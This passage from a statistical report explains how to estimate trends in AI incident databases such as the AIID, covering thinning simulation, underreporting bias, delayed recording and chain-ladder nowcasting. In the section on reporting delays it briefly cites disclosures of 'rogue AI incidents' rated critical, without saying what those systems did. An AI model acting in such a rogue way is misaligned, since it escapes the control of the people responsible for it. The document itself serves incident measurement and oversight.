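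Resampling also creates duplicate dates. If the analyst chooses a new bandwidth for every sample, these ties can make cross-validation select a bandwidth close to zero, as rounded dates do. Neither the bootstrap nor a Poisson interval allows for clustering. *A valid and fast spatial bootstrap for correlation functions* (2008) found in simulations that Poisson intervals had close to their stated coverage only when points were unclustered or weakly clustered. The paper studied correlations between points in space, but the same problem applies to rates. One remedy for incident data is to resample whole campaigns or search batches instead of single records.

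Both methods also inherit the bias of the smoothed curve, so a band around a flattened peak may miss the true one.

### Simulating histories by thinning

Simulation avoids duplicate dates by generating new histories from the fitted curve. The standard algorithm comes from Lewis and Shedler (1979), in *Simulation of nonhomogeneous poisson processes by thinning*:

1. Choose a constant M that is at least as high as μ̂(t) everywhere in the period.
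2. Starting at time zero, draw an exponential waiting time with mean 1/M and move forward by that amount to a candidate time s.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Keep the candidate if the number is no greater than μ̂(s)/M, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from s until the time passes the end of the period.

For the rate that rises from 2 to 4 a month, M can be 4. Suppose the first waiting time is 0.30 months. The rate at that point is 2.05, so the algorithm has a 51% chance of keeping the candidate. It draws a random number of 0.71, which is above 0.51, and discards the candidate. If the next waiting time is 0.15 months, the second candidate falls at 0.45 months and has a 52% chance of being kept. This time the random number is 0.22, so the algorithm keeps it. Over the year, the algorithm generates 48 candidates and keeps 36 on average.

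If M is too low, the result is distorted without any warning. With M = 3, the simulated rate could not rise above 3, and the expected total would be 33 instead of 36. The only drawback of setting M too high is that more candidates are generated and rejected. The free R package *nhppp*, available on CRAN, implements thinning and two other methods.

The analyst simulates perhaps 1,000 histories and fits a curve to each, choosing the bandwidth or penalty again every time. The middle 95% of the fitted rates at each date forms a band that shows how much the estimate varies. The same histories provide fairer limits for the earlier checks. The Poisson model is doubtful if the real data have a larger dispersion ratio, a longer run or a bigger difference in the time-rescaling check than 95% of the simulated histories.

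The algorithm uses the same theorem as the model of missing reports, but here the analyst sets the probability of keeping each candidate, and the discarded candidates never happened. The incidents missing from a database did happen, and the probability p(t) that an incident was recorded is unknown. Simulating from μ̂(t) therefore produces more examples of what the database might have recorded, but it cannot fill in the incidents the database missed.

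These intervals and bands describe only the recorded rate. For the AIID's 362 incidents in 2025, a 95% Poisson interval for the expected total runs from about 326 to 401. If the recording probability were 26% or 53%, as in the earlier six-stage example, the number of incidents that actually happened would be about 1,380 or 680. The difference between those two estimates is far larger than the width of the interval, and more recorded incidents would narrow the interval but not reduce that difference.

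## How uneven reporting biases the rate, and when that matters

As records accumulate, an analyst can narrow the bandwidth or relax the roughness penalty, and the estimate at time t converges to the recorded rate, μ(t) = p(t)λ(t), where λ(t) is the rate at which incidents happen and p(t) is the probability that an incident is recorded. Adding records does not remove the gap between μ(t) and λ(t).

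For trends, the useful form comes from taking logarithms and differentiating:

d log μ/dt = d log λ/dt + d log p/dt

The growth rate of recorded incidents is the growth rate of all incidents plus the growth rate of p, the probability that an incident is recorded. If p is constant, the database gives the right trend, even if it records only 5% of incidents. If p grows by 1% a month, it adds about one percentage point to the monthly growth of recorded incidents, whether p started at 5% or at 50%.

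### Why incident dates cannot separate p from λ

The log-likelihood of the recorded incidents is

ℓ = Σᵢ log[p(tᵢ) λ(tᵢ)] − ∫₀ᵀ p(t) λ(t) dt

Multiplying λ by any positive function c(t) and dividing p by the same function leaves the product pλ unchanged at every moment, so both terms of ℓ are unchanged too. The new pair therefore fits the data exactly as well as the old one. The only restriction is that c(t) must be at least p(t), because p/c is a probability and cannot exceed one.

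If c = p, the database misses nothing and λ equals μ, which is the lowest occurrence rate the data allow. There is no upper limit, because c can be arbitrarily large.

Researchers in several other fields have met the same problem. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes how hard it is to tell many rarely reported events from a few usually reported ones. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves a version of the result for problems that residents report to their city. In ecology, *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) makes the same point about maps of animal sightings.

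Explanatory variables help only if they affect just one of the two factors. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) gives the example of koalas whose numbers depend only on elevation, while people's chance of seeing them depends only on the distance to a road. Sightings then show how elevation affects koala numbers, but not how many koalas there are. They also cannot show whether koalas avoid roads, because people are less likely to see a koala far from a road. A chatbot launch creates the same problem for AI incidents because it increases both the use of AI and journalists' interest in AI.

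Information about p has to come from another source. Hefley (2013), in *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data*, reached that conclusion for whooping crane sightings, which contain no information on how likely people were to notice a bird. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) notes that the true rate and the reporting rate cannot be identified separately without some completely reported counts.

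### A slow rise in recording

Suppose incidents happen at a constant 20 a month while p rises by the same percentage each month, from 0.2 to 0.4 over two years. The recorded rate doubles from 4 to 8 a month. It grows by about 2.9% a month (2^(1/24) ≈ 1.029), entirely because p rose.

The database would hold about 138 incidents from the two years. A Poisson regression with a steady growth rate would typically give a 95% interval of 0.5% to 5.5% a month, which excludes zero. With ten times as many incidents, the interval would narrow to between 2.1% and 3.7%, so the analyst would be more confident in the wrong answer. The checks for dispersion and rescaled gaps would not reveal the error, because the recorded incidents do form a Poisson process with a growing rate.

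This false growth has a limit, because p cannot exceed one. If p kept rising at the same pace, it would reach one 32 months after the end of the data, and the recorded count would then level off at 20 a month. But a forecast that extended the fitted curve would keep rising.

### A complete outage

The opposite case is a period in which the database records nothing, for example because a news feed fails and nobody processes the missing articles later. Suppose the outage lasts from day 8 to day 12 and the analyst uses an Epanechnikov kernel with h = 5 days. At day 10, the outage covers the part of the kernel between u = −0.4 and u = 0.4, which has an area of

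∫ ¾(1 − u²) du = 1.5 × (0.4 − 0.4³/3) = 0.568

Only 0.432 of the kernel's weight falls on time when the database was working, so if the true recorded rate outside the outage is one incident a day, the expected estimate is 0.43. The dip extends beyond the outage because every estimate within five days of it includes some of the missing time. The curve starts to fall on day 3 and does not fully recover until day 17.

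An outage is like an edge in the middle of the data, so the correction for edges works here too. The analyst divides by the share of the kernel that covers observed time:

corrected μ̂(t) = μ̂(t) / [(1/h) ∫ K((t − s)/h) ds], integrating only over times s when the database was working

At day 10 this gives 0.432/0.432, or one incident a day. The correction increases the standard error by about a third over an uninterrupted record, and it assumes that the rate during the outage was similar to the rate around it. If h were less than 2 days, there would be no estimate at day 10 because no observed time would fall inside the kernel. In a monthly spline model, the equivalent correction is to count only the days when reporting was working in the offset, such as log 26 for a 30-day month with four days missing.

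The analyst needs evidence of the outage other than the gap itself, such as an entry in the recording log. At one incident a day, chance alone produces about seven gaps of more than four days in a year. Treating them all as outages would wrongly remove 33 incident-free days and raise the estimated rate by 10%. An editor's holiday is usually not an outage either, because the editor can add the missed incidents later under their original dates.

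### Selective recording

Databases are more likely to record some kinds of incident than others. Stanford HAI describes the AI Incident Database (AIID) as skewed towards English-language media and highly visible cases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, novel and dramatic harms to individuals are the most likely to be included, and slow harms spread across many people are the least likely. This bias affects the apparent mix of incidents as well as their number.

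In the following example, the same number of incidents happen in both years, but in the second year editors start using translation software to search for cases in other languages.

| | Incidents each year | p, year 1 | Recorded, year 1 | p, year 2 | Recorded, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 100 | 40% | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| Other countries | 300 | 5% | 15 | 15% | 45 |
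| Total | 400 | | 55 | | 85 |

The recorded total rises by 55%, the same as the AIID's rise from 2024 to 2025. Other countries have 75% of incidents throughout, but their share of recorded incidents rises from 27% to 53%, which makes it look as if AI harm has spread around the world.

A shift in the mix of incidents can also distort the trend in the total even when no recording probability changes, as in the earlier example of deepfake scams and hiring decisions. If the probabilities stay at their first-year values and incidents in other countries double to 600, the total number of incidents rises by 75%, but the number recorded rises by only 27%, from 55 to 70. The trend in the recorded total may therefore be wrong even if p is constant for each kind of incident, which guarantees the right trend only within each kind.

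This makes published breakdowns hard to interpret. An MIT site's classifications of every AIID record, made with a language model, show that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. Cheap deepfake tools are a good reason to expect a real shift, but searches of fact-checking sites, like those Atherton ran in the Balkans, also find deepfakes more readily than failures of capability. MIT warns of sampling bias and recommends validating any trend with further analysis.

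### Recording that responds to earlier incidents

So far, p has changed for reasons unrelated to individual incidents. But a famous incident can lead journalists and editors to look for similar ones, which violates the thinning theorem's independence assumption.

Suppose that an average of 20 ordinary incidents happen each month and the database records 20% of them, but 40% in any month that follows a famous case. If famous cases happen at a rate of 0.4 a month, a third of months follow at least one. The database then records an average of 5.3 ordinary incidents a month, and the variance of the monthly counts is 1.7 times their mean, although the incidents themselves follow a Poisson distribution.

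Increased recording after a famous case also exaggerates growth. If ordinary incidents and famous cases both double, the share of months that follow a famous case rises from 33% to 55%. The average recording probability then rises from 27% to 31%, so the number of recorded incidents grows by a factor of 2.3 instead of 2, even if the database's staff and rules stay the same.

Limited editing time has the opposite effect. An editor who can process only 30 cases a month adds 30 whether 60 or 600 incidents happen, so p falls as incidents increase and the recorded count stays flat.

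### Discoveries of introduced species

Ecologists have studied a similar problem since at least 2004. Ships and traders carry species into new waters, but biologists may not find them until years later. Cohen and Carlton (1998), in *Accelerating Invasion Rate in a Highly Invaded Estuary*, reported that invasions of San Francisco Bay and its delta were accelerating. Solow and Costello (2004), in *Estimating the Rate of Species Introductions from the Discovery Record*, pointed out that a record of discoveries combines two processes, the arrival of species and their discovery.

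Their model follows each year's arrivals until someone discovers them. Let I(s) be the expected number of species introduced in year s and π(j) the chance of finding an undiscovered species in year j. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation* gives the expected number of discoveries in year t in this form:

D(t) = Σₛ≤ₜ I(s) × π(t) × (1 − π(s)) × … × (1 − π(t − 1))

Each term is the number of species that arrived in year s, multiplied by the chance that biologists missed a species every year before t and then found it in year t. When s = t, there are no earlier years, so the chance is π(t).

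Yearly discoveries can rise even if neither the arrival rate nor the chance of discovery changes. If ten species arrive every year and biologists have a 5% chance of finding each undiscovered one in any year, they find 0.5 species on average in the first year, 4.0 in the tenth and 6.4 in the twentieth, because undiscovered species accumulate. *A null model of temporal trends in biological invasion records* (2006) finds that a constant rate of introductions can produce an exponentially rising record.

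An apparent acceleration can still be real. Solow and Costello estimated that introductions to the San Francisco estuary rose from 0.3 a year in 1850 to 2.3 in 1995. In the documentation for *alien*, a free R package for this kind of model, a refit of the same data gives a similar rise, with growth of 1.4% a year. But the reported standard error of the annual growth rate is 1.8, over a hundred times the estimate of 0.014, and those of the discovery parameters run into the thousands. Errors that large suggest that the numerical approximation failed, so they can't be used to calculate intervals. They are still a sign that the data barely determine how much of the trend in the record comes from arrival and how much from discovery.

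The model can separate introductions from survey effort only because it assumes that introductions grow or decline exponentially and that survey effort changes in only one direction, as McGeoch, Buba and colleagues explain in *Invasion trends*. Neither assumption is always true, and breaking either one affects the estimate. When they applied the model to worldwide records of alien plants, the estimated introduction rate was lower than the rate of new records in 2000 but probably higher in 1960. In individual countries, introductions could be accelerating, stable or slowing. An international agreement calls for cutting the rate of introductions by at least 50% by 2030, but McGeoch and colleagues argue that raw records cannot show whether countries have met that target.

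AI incidents that no editor has found accumulate in the same way, so counts by entry date can rise without any increase in harm.

### Which questions need a correction

Some uses of a database require no estimate of p at all. For others, the answer depends on how p changed.

| Question | Is a correction for p needed? |
|---|---|
| How many records will editors add next year? | No |
| What is the smallest number of incidents that could have happened? | No, after removing duplicates and non-incidents |
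| Is one kind of incident growing faster than another? | No, if both kinds have the same p(t) |
| Are incidents becoming more frequent? | Yes, unless p was constant |
| How many incidents happened? | Yes, unless p was close to one |
| Did a law reduce incidents? | Yes, unless p was the same before and after |
| Is AI becoming safer per use? | Yes, unless p was constant, and exposure data as well |

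An editor planning next year's workload needs the rate at which records arrive, so the forecast should include the effect of improvements in recording. The hackathon team's median forecast for 2030 is reasonable for this purpose, with allowance for incidents that editors add years later.

A lower bound on harm also needs no correction for p, but it needs clean data. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and stories that combined many cases left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day period, so it can count a lawsuit or follow-up story months later as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues still consider a database that overcounts some incidents a reasonable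 lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many others go unreported.

They also argue that trends are more reliable than levels because stable biases cancel in a comparison of two periods. This is true when p is stable for the kind of incident being counted, but it is harder to justify for a whole database, where the mix of incidents changes.

Comparing two kinds of incident can remove changes in p. If kinds A and B have the same recording probability, then

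μ_A(t)/μ_B(t) = p(t)λ_A(t) / [p(t)λ_B(t)] = λ_A(t)/λ_B(t)

If an incident from group A is always twice as likely to enter the database as one from group B, the ratio of A's recorded incidents to B's is twice the true ratio, but its trend is still correct. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) relies on a similar idea when it pools data on several species. For AI incidents, comparing two robotaxi companies in the same city would be more convincing than comparing robotaxis with hiring software, because the same reporters and rules apply to both companies.

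Comparing two kinds of incident, A and B, adds random variation. Suppose records of A rise from 10 to 30 while those of B rise from 20 to 30. A has doubled relative to B, but the 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.8 to 5.0. We also cannot tell from this comparison whether A became more frequent or B became rarer.

Before-and-after comparisons of a law are especially prone to reporting bias because the law itself can change p. If a law cuts incidents by 30% but its reporting duties raise the recording probability from 20% to 40%, recorded incidents rise by 40% and the law appears to have failed.

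Costello, Drake and Lodge (2007), in *Evaluating an Invasive Species Policy*, studied a real dispute of this kind. Ships were carrying foreign species into the North American Great Lakes in their ballast water. The United States asked ships to exchange this water in mid-ocean from 1990 and required it from 1993. Biologists then discovered new species more often than before, and some analysts concluded that the rule did not work.

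Costello and colleagues modelled 24 animal species discovered from 1959 to 2000, allowing for ship traffic and for delays in discovery. They estimated that introductions per ship rose 22% after the rule, but the 95% interval ran from a complete stop in introductions to a doubling of the rate. Even a perfect rule could not prevent later discoveries of species that had already arrived. If biologists find 10% of undiscovered species each year, about half of those present when a rule begins would still be undiscovered six years later.

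Estimating risk per use requires estimating exposure as well as correcting for p. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of usage for the most advanced AI systems and discusses biases in both. It also tests how much the result changes when one or two components are left out. This test can show whether the result depends on a single source, but it cannot detect an increase in press attention that affects every source of incidents equally.

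A correction can also make an estimate worse. Buba, Kiflawi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating models for estimating introduction rates of alien species from discovery records*, compared several models on simulated data. The model that assumed perfect detection usually did best when the chance of detection was high, but did poorly when it was low. When detection rose and fell over time, which they considered the most realistic case, outside data on search effort substantially improved the estimates. The perfect-detection model might therefore suit fatal robotaxi crashes, which few people would overlook, but not discriminatory hiring decisions.

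### Two published charts

The best-known chart of AI incidents shows the AIID's annual totals. In Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, they stay under 100 until 2022 and reach 362 in 2025. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the series and notes that it probably undercounts incidents, especially in regions with less media coverage. An undercount makes the totals too low, but most readers use the chart to judge the trend. If the database missed the same share of incidents each year, the trend would be unaffected, so it matters more whether that share changed.

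Stanford HAI reports that the OECD's monitor also shows a sharp increase, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. This is only weak confirmation, because the two databases probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, p rises in both databases and both curves go up.

The falling share of incidents and hazards in AI news, which the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also charts, depends on two recording probabilities. If M(t) is the rate of all AI events and q(t) the chance that the monitor captures one, the share is

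p(t)λ(t) / [q(t)M(t)]

Dividing incidents by AI events cancels any change that affects p and q by the same factor, such as adding newspapers to the feed. But if incidents double while AI events triple, the share falls by a third even though harm has doubled.

The monitor counts some things as hazards even though no AI system did harm or came close to it. In September 2026, for example, it listed a bank chief executive's warning about job losses and a call by experts for talks between the United States and China. Anyone using the monitor to study harm should filter out the hazards first.

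### The break-even test

An analyst without an estimate of p can still work out how much it would have to change to overturn a conclusion. If the record grew by a factor G, then

G = (growth factor of p) × (growth factor of λ)

Incidents did not become more frequent if p also grew by a factor of G or more, so we have to judge how plausible such a rise in p is. A rise that large is impossible if p started above 1/G, because p cannot exceed one.

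For the AIID from 2024 to 2025, G is 362/233, or 1.55, with a 95% Poisson interval of 1.3 to 1.8. Recording alone could explain the rise if p was at most 64% in 2024 and then grew by 55%. If the share of incidents passing each of the six stages from harm to record rose from 80% to 86%, p would increase by about that much. A change in Atherton's hours could also account for a large part of the rise. The annual totals alone therefore don't establish that incidents became more frequent.

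A company survey provides a partial outside check because it does not depend on news coverage. Stanford HAI and McKinsey found that the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. If we count these groups as 4 and 1.5 incidents per organisation and ignore all other answers, the average rises by about a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.1. If we also include the remaining organisations and assume they had eight incidents each, the average hardly changes. Both results are well below 55%. But companies may not notice or admit every incident, and the survey probably misses most deepfake scams against private individuals, which make up much of the AIID.

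Growth in AI use, however, suggests that incidents did increase. The figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected put ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Linear interpolation between these figures gives an average for 2025 that is 2.6 times the average for 2024. If AI use in general grew that much, harm per use would have had to fall by 62% for the number of incidents to stay constant. In the self-harm case study, where companies had made large improvements, harm per use fell by an estimated 44%. Some real increase in incidents is therefore likely, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the growth in use, not from the AIID's totals.

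The recording probability may also have fallen. Reporters cover the first robotaxi to block an ambulance but may not cover the fiftieth, and the same applies to lawyers who cite invented cases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that once a harm is common enough to detect across a whole population, as with non-consensual sexual deepfakes, surveys must replace counts of individual reports, which no longer work. If p halved between 2024 and 2025, the AIID's 55% growth would mean that incidents had more than tripled.

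Incidents can lose news value as they become more common, which can hide growth for years. Suppose that p, the chance of recording each incident, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of incidents. When incidents quadruple, p halves, so the number recorded only doubles. If newspapers print one story a month about a type of failure however often it happens, the number recorded doesn't grow at all.

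The direction of the bias probably differs between kinds of incident. Recording probably improved for deepfakes in countries whose press Atherton searched, so their recorded growth is likely to be too high. Invented legal citations and minor robotaxi obstructions have become routine, so their recorded growth may well be too low. Running the test separately for each kind is more informative than running it on the total, provided the analyst removes duplicates first. For the self-harm cases in the OECD's monitor, G is 9.6 before cleaning and 3 afterwards. With only one case in 2024, even a G of 3 could easily be due to chance.

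## Correcting for reports that have not arrived yet

The newest months in an incident database usually show too few incidents, because some have not been added yet. Atherton's round-up for May to July 2026 includes 15 incidents from July. Twelve happened in the first 15 days of the month and only three in the remaining 16. If each incident were equally likely to fall on any day, a split this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. More likely, incidents from late July had at most two weeks to be reported in the news and then recorded in the database before the round-up's cutoff.

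This problem is known as right truncation. An incident from two weeks ago appears in the data only if it was reported within two weeks, and the database has no record of the others or of how many there are. Nowcasting uses the usual pattern of reporting delays to estimate how many are still to come.

### Two delays

The recording delay is the time from an incident to its database entry. It is the sum of the publication delay, from the incident to the first public report, and the editorial delay, from that report to the entry.

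*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a long publication delay. OpenAI rated two of the newly disclosed incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, so no editor could have added them sooner. The lag in the summer's robotaxi records is probably due more to editorial delay, because Atherton was working through older press coverage. Eight of the 11 records with a date describe events from earlier quarters, including a February 2025 collision that injured a cyclist in San Francisco.

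A correction for database counts has to include both the delay before the press reports an incident and the delay before editors enter the report. Suppose the press reports half of all incidents in the quarter they happen and half in the next, and editors enter half of all reports in the quarter they appear and half in the next. Only 25% of incidents then enter the database in the quarter they happen. An analyst who corrected for the publication delay alone would divide the newest count by 50% instead of 25% and get half the true number.

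### Dividing by the share that has arrived

Let G(u) be the chance that the recording delay is at most u, for an incident that eventually gets a record. If the analyst downloads the database at time T, an incident from time t has had T − t to arrive. The rate of incidents visible in the download is therefore

μ(t) × G(T − t)

The thinning theorem applies again here, with G as the chance of keeping each incident. If N incidents from some period have arrived, the nowcast for that period is N/G. For example, if 12 have arrived and G is 60%, the nowcast is 20. The nowcast estimates the recorded rate μ(t), so it leaves out incidents that are never recorded.

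Small values of G make the nowcast unreliable. For a Poisson count and a known G, the standard error of N/G is about (√N)/G. Twelve incidents with a G of 60% and two incidents with a G of 10% both give a nowcast of 20, but the standard error is 5.8 in the first case and 14 in the second. Dividing by G also fails when no reports have arrived, because the nowcast is then zero whatever the value of G. If 20 incidents will eventually get a record and G is 5%, there is a 37% chance that the count is still zero.

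In a spline model, the analyst can avoid this problem by adding log G to the offset for the number of days. The counts are unchanged, so they keep their Poisson variance, and an empty recent month pulls the curve down only slightly because the expected number of records for it is already low. With a kernel estimator, the analyst weights each incident by 1/G(T − tᵢ). The main difficulty in both methods is estimating G.

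### Estimating delays from truncated data

Delays calculated from all the records in a database seem too short, because recent incidents with long delays are still missing. Suppose 100 incidents happen every quarter, and editors enter half of them in the same quarter and half in the next. After four quarters the database holds 350 records, of which 200, or 57%, have no delay. The true share is 50%, but the late half of the newest quarter's incidents has not been entered yet. Growth makes the error worse. If incidents double every quarter, the apparent share is 68%, because a larger share of the records comes from recent quarters.

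The solution is to ask a question that truncated data can answer. Among incidents that arrived within d quarters, what fraction took exactly d? This fraction is the reverse-time hazard, h(d). To estimate it, the analyst uses only incident quarters that are at least d quarters old, since every delay up to d has had time to appear in them. The hazards then give G, working backwards from the longest delay:

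G(d − 1) = G(d) × [1 − h(d)]

Stephen Lagakos and colleagues used this reverse-time approach in 1988 to study how long AIDS took to develop in people infected by blood transfusions. Growth in the number of incidents doesn't bias the estimates, because the numerator and denominator of each fraction count incidents from the same quarters.

With exact dates, an analyst can fit a smooth delay distribution instead. Each incident contributes g(dᵢ)/G(T − tᵢ) to the likelihood, where g is the density of delays and dᵢ is the incident's delay. Dividing by G(T − tᵢ) corrects for the data not yet being able to include delays longer than T − tᵢ.

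The AI Incident Database (AIID) round-ups provide the data for a quarterly version of this correction. The four round-ups covering August 2025 to July 2026 give a table of incidents by when they happened and when they entered the database.

| Incident quarter | Entered Aug–Oct 2025 | Entered Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Entered Feb–Apr 2026 | Entered May–Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Nov 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
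| Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Feb–Apr 2025 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| May–Jul 2025 | 27 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 48 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | | 62 | 28 | 17 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | | | 45 | 28 |
| May–Jul 2026 | | | | 56 |
| No date | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The table starts in August 2025 because the round-ups from earlier that year cover two months each, according to the AI Incident Database's blog. The blog also has monthly round-ups for January to July 2024, which would support a finer table for that period.

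The last four incident quarters have a complete history from the first quarter onwards. Three of them are old enough to show a delay of one quarter. Those three have 48 + 62 + 45 = 155 records with no delay and 17 + 28 + 28 = 73 with a delay of one quarter, so h(1) is 73/228, or 32%. In the same way, h(2) is 26/181, or 14%, and h(3) is 11/85, or 13%. If G is set to 100% at a delay of three quarters, it is 87% at two, 75% at one and 51% at zero.

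### The chain-ladder method

Insurers reach the same result by a different route. They know how many claims have arrived from recent accidents and have to set aside money for those still to come. In the chain-ladder method, they multiply the claims received so far by a growth factor for each further period of delay. For the AIID, the first factor is (155 + 73)/155, or 1.47, the second is 1.17 and the third is 1.15. Each factor equals 1/(1 − h), so the two methods agree exactly. A Poisson regression with one term for each incident quarter and one for each delay gives the same forecasts again, and an analyst can run it in R:

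`glm(count ~ factor(quarter) + factor(delay), family=poisson)`

The May–July 2026 nowcast is 56 × 1.47 × 1.17 × 1.15, or 110. The other quarters need fewer factors.

| Incident quarter | Records so far | Share arrived | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 85 | 100% | 85 |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 107 | 87% | 123 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 73 | 75% | 98 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 56 | 51% | 110 |

The uncorrected counts fall by nearly half between the winter and the following summer, but the nowcasts fall by about 10%, which is well within the range of chance. If the counts are Poisson, a 95% range for the May–July total runs from about 85 to 136. A little over a third of the variance comes from uncertainty about the growth factors, and the rest from chance variation in how many incidents have arrived and how many are still to come. Batches of related records would widen the range. Thomas Mack's 1993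 standard error for the chain-ladder method does not assume Poisson counts, but it needs several rows for each factor, and the third factor here comes from a single row.

The 100% in the first row is an assumption, because the table ends in July 2026. Two older quarters suggest that more records will arrive. Four quarters after the incidents happened, editors added another 13 from May–July 2025 and four from February–April 2025. The earliest records for both quarters predate the table. Estimating those missing records from the chain-ladder pattern gives totals of about 89 and 71 after three quarters, so the later additions raised the combined total by about 11%. The same increase would raise the May–July 2026 nowcast from 110 to 122.

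### Why one round-up is not enough

If the delays are taken from a single round-up, the estimate depends heavily on which one is used. In Atherton's winter list, 62 of the 107 dated records (58%) describe incidents from the same quarter, compared with 56 of 144 (39%) in the summer list. Dividing the 56 summer incidents by these shares gives estimated totals of 97 and 144.

The second figure is not a real estimate, because it does not depend on the delays. Dividing a round-up's 56 incidents by its own share, 56/144, always gives 144, which is the number of dated records that editors added.

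The first is a real estimate, but it is biased because a round-up combines incidents from quarters with different numbers of incidents. The expected number of records with delay d in a round-up for quarter q is μ(q − d)g(d), where μ is now the number of incidents per quarter that eventually get a record and g(d) is the share of those with delay d. If incidents are growing, earlier quarters had fewer of them and contribute fewer late records, so delays look too short. Suppose the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20% for delays of zero, one and two quarters. If incidents grow by 55% a year, as the AIID's annual totals did between 2024 and 2025, 54% of the records in each round-up have zero delay, rather than the true 50%.

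Searches for old incidents have the opposite effect. Suppose a round-up would normally have 100 records, 50 of them from the current quarter. If an editor finds 40 more records from earlier quarters, the same-quarter share falls from 50% to 36%, and the nowcast rises from 100 to 140 even though the search found no new incidents from the current quarter.

The main table shows signs of such searching. Within a row, the counts should normally shrink as the delay grows. But editors added 21 incidents to the three rows for February to October 2025 in spring 2026, and 29 in the summer. The chain-ladder method removes the bias caused by growth, but it treats these extra old records as evidence of long delays.

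### When the delays change

The same table can be used to test the method on data that were not used to fit it. Applied to only the first three round-ups, which end in April 2026, the chain-ladder method would have predicted that the summer round-up would add 18 incidents from February–April and 12 from the winter. Editors added 28 and 17, or 45 in total instead of 31. The difference is about 1.7 standard deviations, so it could be chance. But six of the 45 came from the search of Kosovo's press, and late records have become more common in every quarter. For each incident entered in the quarter it happened, editors added 0.35 in the next quarter for incidents from August–October 2025, 0.45 for those from the winter and 0.62 for those from February–April 2026.

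The choice of delay pattern therefore has a large effect on the latest figure.

| Delay pattern used for May–July 2026 | Delays covered | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| Winter round-up alone | All | 97 |
| Summer round-up alone | All | 144 |
| Chain-ladder, all four round-ups | Up to three quarters | 110 |
| Chain-ladder, Kosovo search removed | Up to three quarters | 99 |
| Chain-ladder, latest factors only | Up to three quarters | 124 |

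The fourth row leaves out all 15 records from the Kosovo search, then adds the eight from May–July back at the end without scaling them up. This assumes that editors have already found nearly all the Kosovo incidents from that quarter. The last row uses only the newest growth factor for each delay, and these factors all come from the summer round-up. Its estimate is the better choice if editors keep searching for old cases as they did that summer, but it is probably too high if they don't.

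The first two rows still differ when they cover the same delays as the others. If we count only delays of up to three quarters, the winter shares give a nowcast of 85 and the summer shares give 112.

Abraham and colleagues recommend letting the delay distribution change over time, with explanatory variables for editorial changes and new regulations. If editors searched for older incidents during a single quarter, a regression on the table can include a term for that quarter that multiplies the number of older incidents added. Analysts can identify such quarters from the recording log. The model then estimates the normal delays from the other quarters and does not treat the search as a lasting change.

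Faster reporting can also cause a serious overestimate. Abraham and colleagues propose legal deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Suppose such a law raised the share of incidents that enter the database in the quarter they happen from 50% to 80%. If 100 incidents happened, 80 would enter that quarter, and dividing by the old 50% would give a nowcast of 160, an apparent surge caused only by the change in reporting.

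A model needs several quarters of data to estimate the new pattern of reporting delays. By then, most incidents from the quarter in which the law took effect have been reported, so the nowcast for that quarter matters less. In the meantime, the analyst has to assume how much faster reporting has become, and should show the result under more than one assumption.

Steady growth in recording effort is harder to correct, however much data there is. Let i be the incident quarter and d the delay, so that editors enter the record in quarter i + d. If their effort multiplies the number of records they add by a factor c every quarter, the expected count is

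μᵢ g(d) cⁱ⁺ᵈ = (μᵢ cⁱ) × (g(d) cᵈ)

The right-hand side describes a database with constant effort, faster growth in incidents and longer delays. The two cases give identical tables. If c is 1.1, effort growing 10% a quarter looks like incidents growing 46% a year. A delay distribution that changes over time can account for an unusual quarter or a sudden shift at a known date, but distinguishing steady growth in effort from steady growth in incidents requires outside data, such as editors' hours.

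A round-up for August to October 2026 would be a good test of the nowcast. The chain-ladder method predicts it will contain about 26 incidents from May to July, with a 95% range of roughly 12 to 41. OpenAI's disclosures could push the number up, because most of the cases OpenAI published by mid-October date from May or June.

### Delays for self-driving cars and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues correct for the publication delay alone, measuring it from the incident date to the report date. For self-driving cars they use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution. With delays in days, its mean is 2.84 and its standard deviation is 2.59, so

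G(u) = Φ[(log u − 2.84)/2.59]

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The median delay is e^2.84, or 17 days. Six months is about 183 days, and the logarithm of 183 is 5.21, which is 0.91 standard deviations above the mean. G is therefore 82%, so 18% of reports take longer than six months. After a year, 12% are still missing.

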